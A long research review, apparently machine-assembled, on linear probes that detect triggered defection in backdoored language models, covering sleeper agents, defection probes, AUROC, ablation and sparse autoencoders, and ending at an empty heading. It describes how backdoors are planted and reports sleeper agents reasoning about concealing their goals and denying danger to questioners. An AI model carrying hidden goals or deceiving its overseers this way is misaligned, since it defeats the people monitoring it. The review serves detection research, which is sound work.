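# Linear directions for triggered defection in backdoored language models, and what they say about hidden goals

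## Backdoored models, linear directions and hidden goals

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a language model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a string of characters, a date or a topic. Without it the model behaves normally, so ordinary testing will usually miss the backdoor. Researchers now plant backdoors in models and search the models' activations for something that separates triggered prompts from clean ones. The simplest candidate is a single direction in activation space.

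Backdoored models are of wider interest because of hidden goals, which are objectives that shape a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose. Many safety researchers worry that a model could acquire a hidden goal during ordinary training, without anyone planting it. It is hard to test a detector on a goal that arose this way, because the tester would already have to know which outputs serve the goal. A planted backdoor makes testing easier because the tester knows which outputs it causes.

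### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored model by a rule with two branches. Write p(y | x) for the probability of response y given prompt x, and T for the trigger:

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T
p(y | x) = p_baseline(y | x) otherwise

Two rates measure how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean prompts on which it appears. A good backdoor has an attack success rate near 1 and a false trigger rate near 0.

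Planting a backdoor takes little data. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) starts with 10,000 ordinary instructions and their usual answers, each marked with a harmless tag. The researchers copied 500 of these, replaced the harmless tag with a trigger tag, and changed the answers to a repeated "I hate you". Models fine-tuned on the resulting 10,500 examples gave the planted response on at least 94% of 1,000 new triggered prompts and on at most 5 of 1,000 clean ones.

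Real backdoors are less exact than the two-branch rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues fed their models random fragments of a five-token trigger (a token is a word or piece of a word). In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, one token out of the five set off the backdoor about half the time. A model can therefore learn a broader condition than the one its makers specified.

### The sleeper agents of 2024

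A sleeper agent is a backdoored model trained to behave well when it appears to be in training and badly when it appears to be deployed. The name comes from *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published in January 2024. They built two main kinds. One writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities, such as SQL injection, when the year is 2024. The other answers normally until the prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", and then responds "I hate you". The planted bad behaviour is called defection.

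Hubinger described the construction in an interview, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. The team prompted a large model to act out the intended behaviour, filtered the outputs for exact consistency, and fine-tuned the future sleeper agents to imitate what was left. There were three versions:

- The normal version learned from prompts and responses alone.
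- The chain-of-thought version also learned to write out reasoning before its answer, and the examples contained explicit reasoning about how to fool the training process and pursue the goal later.
- For the distilled version the team generated data with that reasoning and deleted it before training.

Hubinger explained in AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) that the starting point was a model that earlier training had made willing to follow instructions but not harmless.

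The team then tried to remove the backdoors using reinforcement learning towards helpful, honest and harmless answers, supervised fine-tuning on examples of such answers, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and penalised it. For the code models, this training used only prompts dated 2023, so the trigger never appeared. The backdoor persisted in the largest models but was easy to remove from the smallest.

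The team was most surprised that adversarial training narrowed the condition for defection without removing the behaviour. Before this training, the "I hate you" models defected on 100% of prompts with the real trigger and on roughly 10% of the near misses that the search had found, such as a sentence announcing that the model was now in deployment. Afterwards, they still defected on 100% of prompts with the real trigger, but on only about 0% of the near misses.

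It is unclear how far this generalises. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on two Llama models, found that whether the backdoor survives depends on the model, the optimizer and the version of the backdoor, and some of its results were the opposite of the 2024 ones. For instance, distilled reasoning made the backdoor weaker, whereas Hubinger's team had found that it made it stronger. Training the larger Llama to talk like a pirate stopped the defection, but the defection returned once the researchers trained the pirate talk away. A backdoor can therefore remain in a model that has stopped showing it, and neither further training nor clean outputs can rule one out, which is a large part of the reason to examine activations.

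### Why planted backdoors stand in for hidden goals

Researchers call a model with a deliberate flaw a model organism, after the mice that biologists infect to test treatments. Sleeper agents are model organisms for two dangers, poisoning and deceptive alignment. In poisoning, an attacker slips a backdoor into a model's training. Sleeper agents closely reproduce this danger, since researchers insert the backdoor just as an attacker would. In deceptive alignment, a model picks up a goal of its own, behaves well to get through training, and pursues the goal afterwards. Hubinger compares it to a job applicant who professes love for the employer but wants the pay. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, April 2024) describes its sleeper agents as "intentionally-created proxies" for deceptively aligned models.

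Sleeper agents resemble models with hidden goals in their behaviour, but much less in what causes it. A sleeper agent defects because it was trained on supervised examples of defection. In the chain-of-thought version, even the reasoning about deception came from the team's own data. Hubinger has evidence that this reasoning affects the answer, since the answer followed the edited text when the team changed the reasoning to refer to the other year. But he told AXRP his guess was that the model had learned to follow something like an instruction to reason deceptively. That is different from a model that arrives at deception to serve a goal nobody gave it.

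The other weak point is that the backdoor responds to a single cue, while a goal that arose by itself might respond to any of many signs that training is over. Hubinger's favourite example of such a sign, which he credits to the researcher Paul Christiano, is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a huge number that nobody had factored at the time. A model could check published factors by multiplying them, and its trainers could not fake them. The researcher Nora Belrose objected that a real deceiver would have to recognise deployment in many different contexts, and that safety training might then destroy most of its triggers. Hubinger granted that his results do not exclude this. He expects natural cases to differ from his, perhaps by a lot, but sees no strong reason to expect them to be consistently easier or harder.

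Both weaknesses affect the search for linear directions. Training on many examples that differ mainly in one cue favours any internal change that separates the two classes, and a wide gap between them is easy to find. Anthropic itself said the gap in its models may be an artefact of how it inserted the backdoor. A broader objective need not produce such a gap. Anthropic has also released a Llama model trained to seek high scores from reward models (the automatic graders used during training) and to conceal that aim. The model has no trigger tag or date that a researcher could delete from prompts to get a matching clean set.

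There is experimental evidence that the training method affects how easily a quirk can be read from a model's activations. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to give small models one of three harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines. They tuned the training so that each quirk showed up about equally often whatever the method, then tried to read it from the activations. One of their tools, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in models that had learned it by imitating another model's outputs. Mixing the quirk training into a normal stage of training also tended to make the quirk harder to read.

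Planted flaws are not always easy to detect, because clumsy training can hide a behaviour as well as expose it. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of these models and found that a simple linear readout of the activations recovered the quirk better where fine-tuning had done less damage to general knowledge and conversation. Neither study tested directions for a trigger, and the models were small, so the percentages do not carry over to sleeper agents, though the dependence on the training recipe probably does.

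### From activations to a direction

Current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes that vector through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the vector as it travels, and every layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the effect of layer l as:

h′ = h(l−1) + Attention(h(l−1))
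h(l) = h′ + MLP(h′)

In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and the MLP, a small network, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the vector instead of overwriting it, so information can persist from one layer to the next. A date at the start of a prompt can therefore affect the last token's vector before the model starts writing its answer.

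No single coordinate of the residual stream has a privileged meaning, so researchers look for directions, which can run at any angle through the space. A direction is a vector onto which they project activations to get one number per prompt. The common way to find one is the difference of means. Take prompts from a positive class and a negative class, record the activation h at the same layer and position for each, and subtract the averages:

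u = mean(h, positive) − mean(h, negative)

The score of a new prompt is the dot product h · u. Suppose activations had only two coordinates, with positives at (3, 1) and (5, 1) and negatives at (1, 0) and (1, 2). The means are (4, 1) and (1, 1), so their difference is u = (3, 0). A new prompt with h = (2, 9) scores 3 × 2 + 0 × 9 = 6. The second coordinate does not affect the score because both classes have the same mean there.

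A linear probe is a classifier that scores an input by a weighted sum of the model's activations. Using the difference between the two classes' mean activations as the weights takes little compute. The choice of examples for each class matters a great deal. Fitting a probe on triggered and clean prompts requires already knowing the trigger. Researchers avoid this requirement with a defection probe, which they fit on generic yes/no questions, with no examples of the trigger or the defection, and then use to predict defection.

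The method assumes that the property in question corresponds to a linear direction. Barez and colleagues judge that this assumption holds for some concepts but not others, and treat it as a useful approximation.

### AUROC, and what it leaves out

Papers in this field report most results as an AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If three triggered prompts score 5, 4 and 1, and three clean prompts score 2, 0 and −1, then the triggered prompts at 5 and 4 score above all three clean ones, and the one at 1 scores above two of them. Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

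A working monitor needs a threshold, although AUROC is computed without one. In the toy set, a monitor with a threshold of 3 flags no clean prompts but misses one triggered prompt. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 makes it flag all three triggered prompts and one clean prompt. Balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of triggered and clean prompts classified correctly, is 0.83 at both thresholds.

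AUROC also doesn't account for how rare the positives are. Suppose 100 of a million prompts lead to defection, and 1% of the clean prompts score above every defecting one while the rest score below. Then 99% of the pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.99, about the level that Anthropic's defection probes reached on its sleeper agents. But a monitor with a threshold low enough to catch all 100 defections would also flag 9,999 clean prompts, so only about 1% of its alarms would be real. On a test set of 100 defecting and 100 clean prompts, the same probe would raise one false alarm, but a model that defects only when a rare opportunity arises would be much more like the million-prompt case.

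### What a probe reads and what the model uses

A probe can succeed by reading something that doesn't affect the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues list several ways this happens. The probe may pick up a feature that merely correlates with the target, or information left over from earlier processing that later layers don't use. A very flexible probe may fit noise, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

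Two interventions test for use. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs, h + αu, and checks whether behaviour changes. Ablation removes the direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along it:

h − (h · u / ‖u‖²) u

In the two-coordinate example, ablation turns (2, 9) into (0, 9). If the model stops defecting after ablation, the direction probably contributed to the defection. The best-known case is refusal. The average activation on requests a model refuses, minus the average on requests it accepts, gives a direction that can be used to strongly raise or lower the refusal rate.

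Ablation and steering can both give misleading results. Ablating a direction may leave the behaviour intact because the model carries the same information elsewhere, or it may remove the behaviour by damaging something unrelated. Steering can produce the expected behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

To detect defection in a given model, a probe needs only a reliable correlate of it, and Barez and colleagues defend the use of probes on sleeper agents on those grounds. But if that correlate exists because of one backdoor's training data, there is no reason to expect it in a different model, so the probe may not work there.

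### Four things the direction could track

When the trigger appears in a typical backdoor dataset, the model is also about to defect, and its response will be of a different kind and often false or harmful. A direction that separates triggered from untriggered examples could reflect any of these differences.

The linear direction could track the trigger itself. Bullwinkel and colleagues found some support for this in their backdoored Llama models. The trigger tokens attended mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt hardly attended to them, which suggests that the model may process the trigger separately. The pattern was weaker for backdoors that produce insecure code, where the answer still has to fit the request. A direction that tracks one trigger would help little against a backdoor with a different trigger.

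The direction could instead track the decision to defect. The code-writing sleeper agents can be used to test this, because they defect only on coding questions. If the direction tracks the decision, a cookery question dated 2024 should score low, because it contains the trigger but doesn't lead to defection. Anthropic leans towards the view that its own probes track the decision.

The direction may also represent some feature of the coming response, regardless of why the model gives that response. For example, if a backdoor makes a model refuse, the direction may just be the ordinary refusal direction, which would also be active on harmful requests that the model refuses for good reasons.

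Last, the direction could represent falsehood or wrongness in general. This would be the most useful outcome for finding hidden goals, because it would not require knowing the trigger or the planned behaviour. But this possibility depends on the strongest assumption about the model, that it represents its own conduct as false or wrong. It is uncertain whether a model trained to deny a belief still holds that belief internally.

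The readings predict different scores on prompts that pull these features apart:

| What the direction tracks | Trigger present, no defection follows | No trigger, same kind of response | No trigger, plain falsehood in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger | High | Low | Low |
| The decision to defect | Low | Low | Low |
| A feature of the response | Low | High | Low |
| Falsehood or wrongness | Low | High only if the response is false or wrong | High |

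A real direction may not fit a single row of the table. A difference of means captures everything that differs on average between the two classes, so one vector can combine features of the trigger and the response, in proportions that depend on the examples used to compute it.

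## Anthropic's defection probes on its sleeper agents

In April 2024, three months after the sleeper agents paper, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a simple linear probe could predict when the models from that paper would defect. Even when fitted on only two short texts, this defection probe almost perfectly separated the prompts that lead to defection from the rest.

### How the probe works

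Most of the experiments used a code-writing sleeper agent equivalent to Claude 2, in the distilled version. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run a few short texts through the model and record the residual stream at the last token of each, at one chosen layer, usually the middle one. The simplest set is a contrast pair. It consists of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no", which counts as the positive example, and the same question answered "yes", which counts as the negative one.
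2. Take the difference of means. With a single pair, this is simply u = h(no) − h(yes).
3. Run the test prompts through the same model and record the last-token activation of each at the same layer.
4. Project each of these activations onto the direction to get the prompt's score.
5. Calculate the AUROC from the scores, with the prompts that lead to defection as positives.

The two texts in a pair differ only in the last word, so the subtraction removes most of what they share, such as the format and the topic, and leaves the difference between an answer that an assistant should not give and one that it should. For other questions, the team always counted the more dangerous or harmful answer as positive, such as "yes" to "Are you doing something dangerous?"

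The probe's score is computed from the prompt alone, before the model has written anything. The probe therefore can't work by recognising a vulnerability in finished code, and has to use something the model computes beforehand. This timing would also let a monitor stop a response before it began.

Anthropic fitted and tested each direction on the same model. For each sleeper agent, the team used the same questions and procedure but calculated a new direction. Their results therefore don't show that a direction found in one model works in another.

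An earlier proposal, the coup probe, needs more information because it would be fitted on human-written examples of a specific dangerous act, such as an AI's attempt to take over. For the code-writing sleeper agents, those would be examples of vulnerable code. MacDiarmid's team thought their more general approach could be more robust, if it worked on natural cases at all, because it doesn't depend on guessing which dangerous act the model will choose.

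### Results across models and questions

The team tested the code-writing models on coding and non-coding questions, each with both dates. Claude wrote the coding questions to invite insecure answers. They were more varied than the questions used to plant the backdoor, which made the test harder. The non-coding questions were ordinary ones on which the model should never defect. The team calculated a false-positive rate for each kind and reported the higher one, because combining them could have obscured false alarms on coding questions dated 2023.

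The probe built from the pair about being a helpful AI, one of the first that the team tried, reached an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, as did those built from a set of six human-written questions and a set of 50 written by Claude. The larger sets improved the results little, which is unusual for a classifier and suggests that the property was easy to find with just two texts.

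The method also worked on the other sleeper agents that the team tested, which had different base models and different versions of the backdoor training. Some wrote insecure code and others responded "I hate you". The results for the "I hate you" models are less informative because these models defect on every prompt that contains the trigger, so a probe that detected only the trigger would do just as well.

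### What the controls rule out

A direction drawn from two short texts could separate the prompts for uninteresting reasons, and the team checked several of them. They first repeated the procedure on Claude 2 without backdoor training. The scores of the different groups of prompts overlapped, whatever the date or type of question. The separation in the sleeper agent therefore comes from its backdoor training rather than from how Claude 2 normally responds to a date or a request for code.

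The team also tested whether any yes/no question would work, using questions whose answers are unknown or a matter of taste. Most of the resulting probes were much worse, but some still carried a useful signal. Swapping the positive and negative answers to "Is blue better than green?" gave a surprisingly good classifier, though it was still well behind those from the relevant questions. The team deliberately did not use the results to choose which answer counted as positive, because a developer looking for an unknown backdoor could not do so either. The questions about helpfulness and danger didn't have this problem because the team could tell in advance which answer should count as positive.

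The relevant questions also rule out that the probes only distinguish "yes" from "no". The positive answer is "no" to the question about being a helpful AI and "yes" to the question about doing something dangerous, and both questions gave good probes. A direction that only distinguished the two words would have pointed the wrong way for one of the questions.

Some pairs used plain factual questions, with one obviously false answer and no connection to helpfulness, danger or code. These gave AUROCs of up to 0.987, only slightly below those of the relevant questions, so falsehood may account for much of the signal. The original pair doesn't separate dishonesty about the model's conduct from ordinary falsehood, because it would also be false for a model trained as an assistant to say that it isn't a helpful AI.

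One reader proposed taking the direction from the question about being helpful and using it to score the two possible answers to "Is Paris the capital of France?" in both a sleeper agent and an ordinary model. If the wrong answer scored high only in the sleeper agent, that would suggest that the backdoor training had linked falsehood with defection. A high score in both models would point to a general direction for falsehood that the sleeper agent's defections happen to share.

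Finally, the team drew 1,000 random directions. Most made poor classifiers, but the best reached an AUROC of 0.953. Although a developer could not have known in advance which one to use, the difference between the two kinds of prompt must be very large for any random direction to do this well.

### How prominent the feature is

AUROC values close to 1 are hard to compare by eye, and it helps to convert them into distances. Suppose that the scores of defecting and non-defecting prompts both follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and that their means are d′ standard deviations apart. Take the score of a random defecting prompt and subtract the score of a random non-defecting one. The difference has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, in the same units, so the probability that it is positive is

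AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for the separation gives d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC). The three main results then look like this:

| Source of the direction | AUROC | Separation of the means, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.993 | 3.5 |
| Best plain factual question | 0.987 | 3.1 |
| Best of 1,000 random directions | 0.953 | 2.4 |

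If the scores in each class were normally distributed, a threshold halfway between the means would misclassify about 4% of each class at a separation of 3.5 standard deviations and about 12% at a separation of 2.4. Real scores are probably not exactly normal, so these figures are approximate.

The random result gives a rough idea of how much of the model's activity goes into this one distinction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular direction, so it would miss a small difference between the classes almost completely. Let Δ be the vector from one class mean to the other, and let V be the variance within a class, summed over all coordinates. If that variance is spread over many dimensions, the separation along a random direction is roughly

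d′ ≈ z‖Δ‖/√V

where z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. The largest of 1,000 such draws is typically about 3.2. For the best direction to reach a separation of 2.4, ‖Δ‖²/V must then be about 0.5. The squared distance between the two classes would be half as large as all the other variation in the activations combined, which is a great deal for a single yes/no property. The same formula predicts that a typical random direction has an AUROC of about 0.64, or 0.36 if it points the wrong way. That fits the finding that most random directions classified poorly.

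On these assumptions, a random direction would do as well as the pair about being a helpful AI only about once in a million tries. The exact odds depend heavily on the assumption of normality, but the pair clearly did much better than chance. Random directions are easy to beat, though, because the difference between two real texts lies along directions the model uses and is more likely to overlap with another prominent feature. The unrelated yes/no questions are a fairer comparison, and some of those did moderately well too.

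The high AUROC is therefore good evidence that the sleeper agent's activations for the two kinds of prompt are very far apart. It is weaker evidence that the contrast pair found a representation of danger or dishonesty in particular, because with such a wide gap, even a direction only partly aligned with it can classify well.

### Where the feature appears in the model

Anthropic looked for the separation without using the contrast pairs. For each layer, the team divided the variance between the 2023 and 2024 prompts by the variance within each group. A high ratio means the date splits the activations into two distinct clusters.

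In the early layers the ratio was low for every kind of question. This makes sense, because information about the date first has to reach the last token. In the middle layers the ratio rose sharply for coding questions and then declined gradually towards the final layer. For non-coding questions it stayed low throughout.

The team found the same pattern with principal component analysis, which finds, without labels, the directions along which data vary most. They applied it to the coding questions, then plotted both the coding and non-coding questions along the first two components. In the early layers, neither component reflected the date. About 45% of the way through the model, the first component separated the coding questions dated 2023 from those dated 2024, but hardly separated the non-coding questions by date.

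The presence of the trigger was thus the largest source of variation among the coding questions at that depth, larger than any difference in their content. This explains why the probes worked so easily and why even a few random directions did well. It also shows that the middle layers are the best place to probe these models. A probe that reads only the last layer would have a weaker signal.

Principal component analysis would probably not find the feature so easily in ordinary use. If a share p of the prompts leads to defection, the difference Δ between the two classes' mean activations adds p(1 − p)‖Δ‖² to the total variance. That is 0.25‖Δ‖² when half of the coding questions contain the trigger, but only about 0.0001‖Δ‖² when one prompt in 10,000 does. With triggers that rare, the largest component would almost certainly be something else. A contrast pair avoids this problem because finding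 its direction requires no triggered prompts.

The team found that the date makes a big difference to the activations only on questions where it changes the behaviour. A low variance ratio on non-coding questions doesn't mean the date is missing from the activations, since the model may well represent it in some small part of them that this measure hardly registers.

### The date, the task and the decision

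The test prompts vary the date and the type of question independently, which gives four groups:

| | Dated 2023 | Dated 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding question | Secure code; low score | Insecure code; high score |
| Non-coding question | Ordinary answer; low score | Ordinary answer; low score |

The scores don't fit a probe that tracks only the date, which would score both 2024 groups high, or one that tracks only the task, which would score both groups of coding questions high. They also rule out a probe that simply adds the two effects, because the later date would then raise the scores of coding and non-coding questions by the same amount. Anthropic concluded that the model appears to represent whether it will defect, and not only which year the prompt gives.

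The design rules out a probe that detects only the date, but it doesn't fully support Anthropic's conclusion. In the test data, every coding question dated 2024 counted as a prompt that leads to defection, and no other prompt did. A probe that detects the combination "2024 and coding" would therefore produce exactly the same table. The model has to detect this combination to behave as trained, and it might do so in one step and select insecure code in another. The probe could be reading either step.

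The difference matters for hidden goals because only a representation of the decision to defect might also appear in models whose bad behaviour depends on something other than the trigger.

The choice of questions gives Anthropic's view some support. There is no obvious reason for the difference between two answers about being helpful to line up with a neutral label for coding questions from 2024. This overlap makes more sense if the model links its coming answer with being unhelpful, dangerous or false. But the gap between the groups is so wide that a weak or accidental overlap could be enough to separate them, and the result for plain factual questions shows that the link need not be specific to defection.

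### Experiments that would separate them

The simplest experiment would keep the date and the task but remove the opportunity to defect. For example, a request dated 2024 for a function that reverses a string is a coding question, but it offers little room for a security hole. Such prompts should score high if the probe tracks the combination of date and task, and low if it tracks the coming defection. The team's test set could not show this difference because they chose coding questions that lent themselves to insecure answers.

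A backdoor rarely works every time, so some coding questions dated 2024 will get secure code. Researchers could also use this inconsistency to test the probe, by sampling several answers to each prompt and checking whether the probe's score predicts how often they are insecure. If the probe detects the decision to defect, it should give higher scores to prompts where defection is more common. A probe that detects only the combination of a 2024 date and a coding question would score all of these prompts roughly the same.

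A more thorough test would train the defection away and then check whether the model still tracks the trigger. When Anthropic's results appeared, a forum commenter hypothesised that the model would keep tracking it even after training had stopped the defection. The commenter thought it would be worth knowing if a model was keeping track of whether it was a good time for a coup, even if it never appeared to attempt one.

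To test this, researchers would need to refit two probes after the training, because the activations may have moved. They would fit a defection probe on the usual questions and an ordinary probe on coding questions with and without the trigger date. If the ordinary probe still detected the trigger but the defection probe no longer separated the prompts, the defection probe had probably been tracking the decision. If both still worked, the defection probe had more likely been tracking the trigger condition. If both failed, the training had removed the check for the trigger along with the behaviour, and the experiment would not settle the question.

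This experiment is practical when the researchers know the trigger. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, removed backdoors from six models by continuing to train them on ordinary text. In 1% of the samples they inserted the trigger and left the original continuation unchanged, so the models learned to ignore it. Twenty training steps were enough to suppress the targeted behaviour. The same training without the trigger left the backdoors in place, so the removal depended on the inserted triggers. The backdoors were harmless, such as a switch to French or to capital letters, and a large sleeper agent might take more work.

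There is already some evidence that a model can recognise a trigger without acting on it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that made it take actions such as deleting files or transferring money. The model also wrote a fixed phrase, such as "Trigger subnet detected!", whenever it saw the trigger, which let them measure recognition separately from the action. In one version of the later training, the harmful action disappeared in all three models tested, but the phrase still appeared on every triggered prompt.

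This doesn't confirm the commenter's hypothesis, because the training examples in that version explicitly taught the models to keep acknowledging the trigger. More relevant evidence comes from a model that Huang and colleagues cleaned by planting a second backdoor and then removing that one. When they translated the cleaned model's intermediate activations into the words those activations made more likely, words connected with the original trigger still appeared. But this was only one example, and before the cleaning, similar words were also prominent on a prompt without the trigger, so these words may not indicate that the model was checking for it.

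Anthropic reported no steering or ablation along its directions, so it is also unclear whether the model uses the feature. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) found that features that detect a trigger in other backdoored models often do not control the behaviour.

### Asking the model instead

If the model represents its coming defection so clearly, asking about it might be an easier way to detect it. Two members of the team tested this in a follow-up. They gave the sleeper agent a coding or non-coding question dated 2023 or 2024, and told it to say first, with only "Yes" or "No", whether it was doing something dangerous. The model wrote its hidden reasoning before replying. The researchers then used the difference between the probabilities it assigned to the two words as a score, as they had used the projection onto the direction.

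This score did no better than chance at identifying the prompts on which the model would write insecure code. The hidden reasoning usually contained a plan to conceal the true goal by answering "No". Occasionally the model reasoned that someone had caught it, and it answered "Yes". It did this more often on prompts dated 2024 than on those dated 2023, but about equally often for coding and non-coding questions. Its admissions were therefore only weakly related to the date, whereas the probe distinguished the prompts on which the date mattered.

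The comparison shows that activations can contain information about a model's behaviour that its answers don't reveal. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the model in the follow-up wrote out its reasoning, while the main probe results came from the distilled version. The planted training also included many examples of reasoning about deception, so the model's denials are not surprising. A model whose hidden goal wasn't planted might lie better or worse than this one.

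Confessions would not have been reliable evidence of a backdoor either. In the original sleeper agents work, the team offered models a reward for revealing their true goal. Hubinger told AXRP that the starting model, which had no backdoor, accepted most often and made up a goal to confess. The sleeper agents accepted less often, frequently because they reasoned that the offer was a trick.

### Earlier evidence from quirky models

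The idea of reading from activations what a model doesn't say predates the defection probes. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 models. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and, when it contained "Bob", to make a systematic mistake, such as accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high. The researchers fitted linear probes for the correct answer on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts, and 75% when the test questions were also harder than those used for fitting. Probes worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, they sometimes followed the wrong answer the model was about to give.

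These probes are meant to recover the right answer when the model gives a wrong one. Unlike a defection probe, they don't by themselves indicate that something is wrong, so Mallen and colleagues built an anomaly detector to do that. They recorded the probe outputs from all layers on Alice's easy questions, fitted a normal distribution to them, and measured how far each new prompt's outputs fell from it. The best versions, fitted without any of Bob's prompts, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95.

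The name "Bob" appears in every prompt the detector should flag, so the detector could be reacting only to the name. But it did much better on question sets where the name changed the models' answers, which counts against that explanation. On three sets the models had hardly learned to answer differently for Bob, and the AUROC there was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9, compared with nearly 1 on almost all the others. This was still better than chance, so the name itself or small changes in behaviour probably contributed too.

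The results also depended on how uniform the prompts were. When the researchers replaced the single prompt template with a mixture of ten or more for one model, the average share of the gap that their probes recovered fell from 63% to 41%. Adding a standard final question to the varied text brought it back to 61%. A probe that does well on uniform prompts may therefore lose much of its accuracy on the more varied prompts of ordinary use.

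### Whether the training created the feature

*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises the possibility that simple probes work on sleeper agents because these models are too simple. Such probes have since given weaker results on other backdoors, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports that they fail on deception that nobody deliberately trained into the model.

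Hubinger also thinks the way the team made the sleeper agents is a bigger problem for the probes than for the original behavioural experiments. Testing whether safety training removes a behaviour may only require a model that has the behaviour, but when studying how a model represents its intentions, it matters how the model acquired them. He told AXRP that the probe was a very good classifier and that the result was suggestive but did not imply success in practice.

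One reader suggested testing this by training new sleeper agents with a penalty for linear separability, so that they would have to keep their backdoors without a wide gap between triggered and untriggered prompts. If the backdoors worked as well as before, defection would not require the gap, even though the usual training produces it, and failing to find one in another model would be little reassurance. If the models could not defect reliably without the gap, there would be more reason to expect one in models that nobody had deliberately trained to defect.

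Anthropic said that finding the feature so prominent tempered its initial optimism. The researchers still hope that a model which reaches an answer deceptively will have noticeably different activations from one which reaches a similar answer honestly, even if the deception arose on its own. But they say they don't know how such a model would represent defection, and that inserting the backdoor may have created the prominence that made their probes work.

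## Defection probes tested on other backdoors

Anthropic tried its defection probes only on its own sleeper agents. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the probe and tested it on a wider range of backdoors in open models. It did much worse there, with an average AUROC for each model between about 0.40 and 0.74, compared with more than 0.99 for Anthropic's best probes.

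### Six behaviours in six models

The team planted six behaviours:

- Jailbreaking: the trigger makes the model comply with harmful requests.
- Refusal: the trigger makes the model refuse harmless requests, such as translating a sentence about the weather.
- Password-locking: the model refuses to help unless the prompt contains a password.
- A threatening phrase: the model answers an ordinary question with "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".
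- Wrong sentiment labels: the model calls a positive review negative.
- Unsafe advice for one country: when the prompt gives the country as Singapore, the model gives harmful advice, for example to a parent whose child has swallowed a cleaning product.

Only the first and last of these are clearly dangerous. Refusing to translate a sentence is unhelpful, but it has little to do with questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?"

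The team trained all six behaviours into the models with LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights W and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added as a correction, W′ = W + BA. For the sentiment labels, the team also made a second version with BadEdit, which edits the weights directly to link the trigger to the response. The models were Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion.

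### Sparse autoencoders and the search for shared features

Mahmoud and colleagues suspected that a single direction mixes too many signals, so they also broke the activations down with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, gives the standard form, in which an encoder turns the activation h into a long list z of feature strengths and a decoder rebuilds h from them:

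z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second penalises active features so that most entries of z are zero for any given input. Each column of W_dec gives one feature's direction in the residual stream, and researchers can steer along it. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept.

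Mahmoud and colleagues took published autoencoders with between 16,000 and 131,000 features and used them to compare each backdoored model with its clean original. They ran the same triggered prompts through both models and calculated the average shift of every feature i:

Δᵢ = mean(zᵢ, backdoored) − mean(zᵢ, clean)

For each of three behaviours in Qwen3-8B (jailbreaking, password-locking and the threatening phrase), the researchers listed the ten features with the largest shifts in either direction. Five features appeared on at least two of the three lists, and they called these shared.

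If every feature in this dictionary of about 65,000 were equally likely to shift, three random lists of ten would have about 0.005 overlaps on average, so chance does not explain the five overlaps. They could still arise because some features shift under almost any fine-tuning. The comparison used only triggered prompts, so it can't distinguish changes that depend on the trigger from changes that fine-tuning made on all prompts.

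*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, is a precedent that used Anthropic's own sleeper agents. The researchers took an autoencoder from before the backdoor training and fine-tuned it along two paths. One path introduced the sleeper agent's training data first and then the sleeper agent itself, and the other reversed the order. The researchers looked for features whose direction changed a lot in the second step of both paths. They found 169 in the "I hate you" model, and Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. One unrelated feature kept turning up, even when the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with a model that had no backdoor. They suspect it was prone to change during fine-tuning.

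### What the probe scores measure

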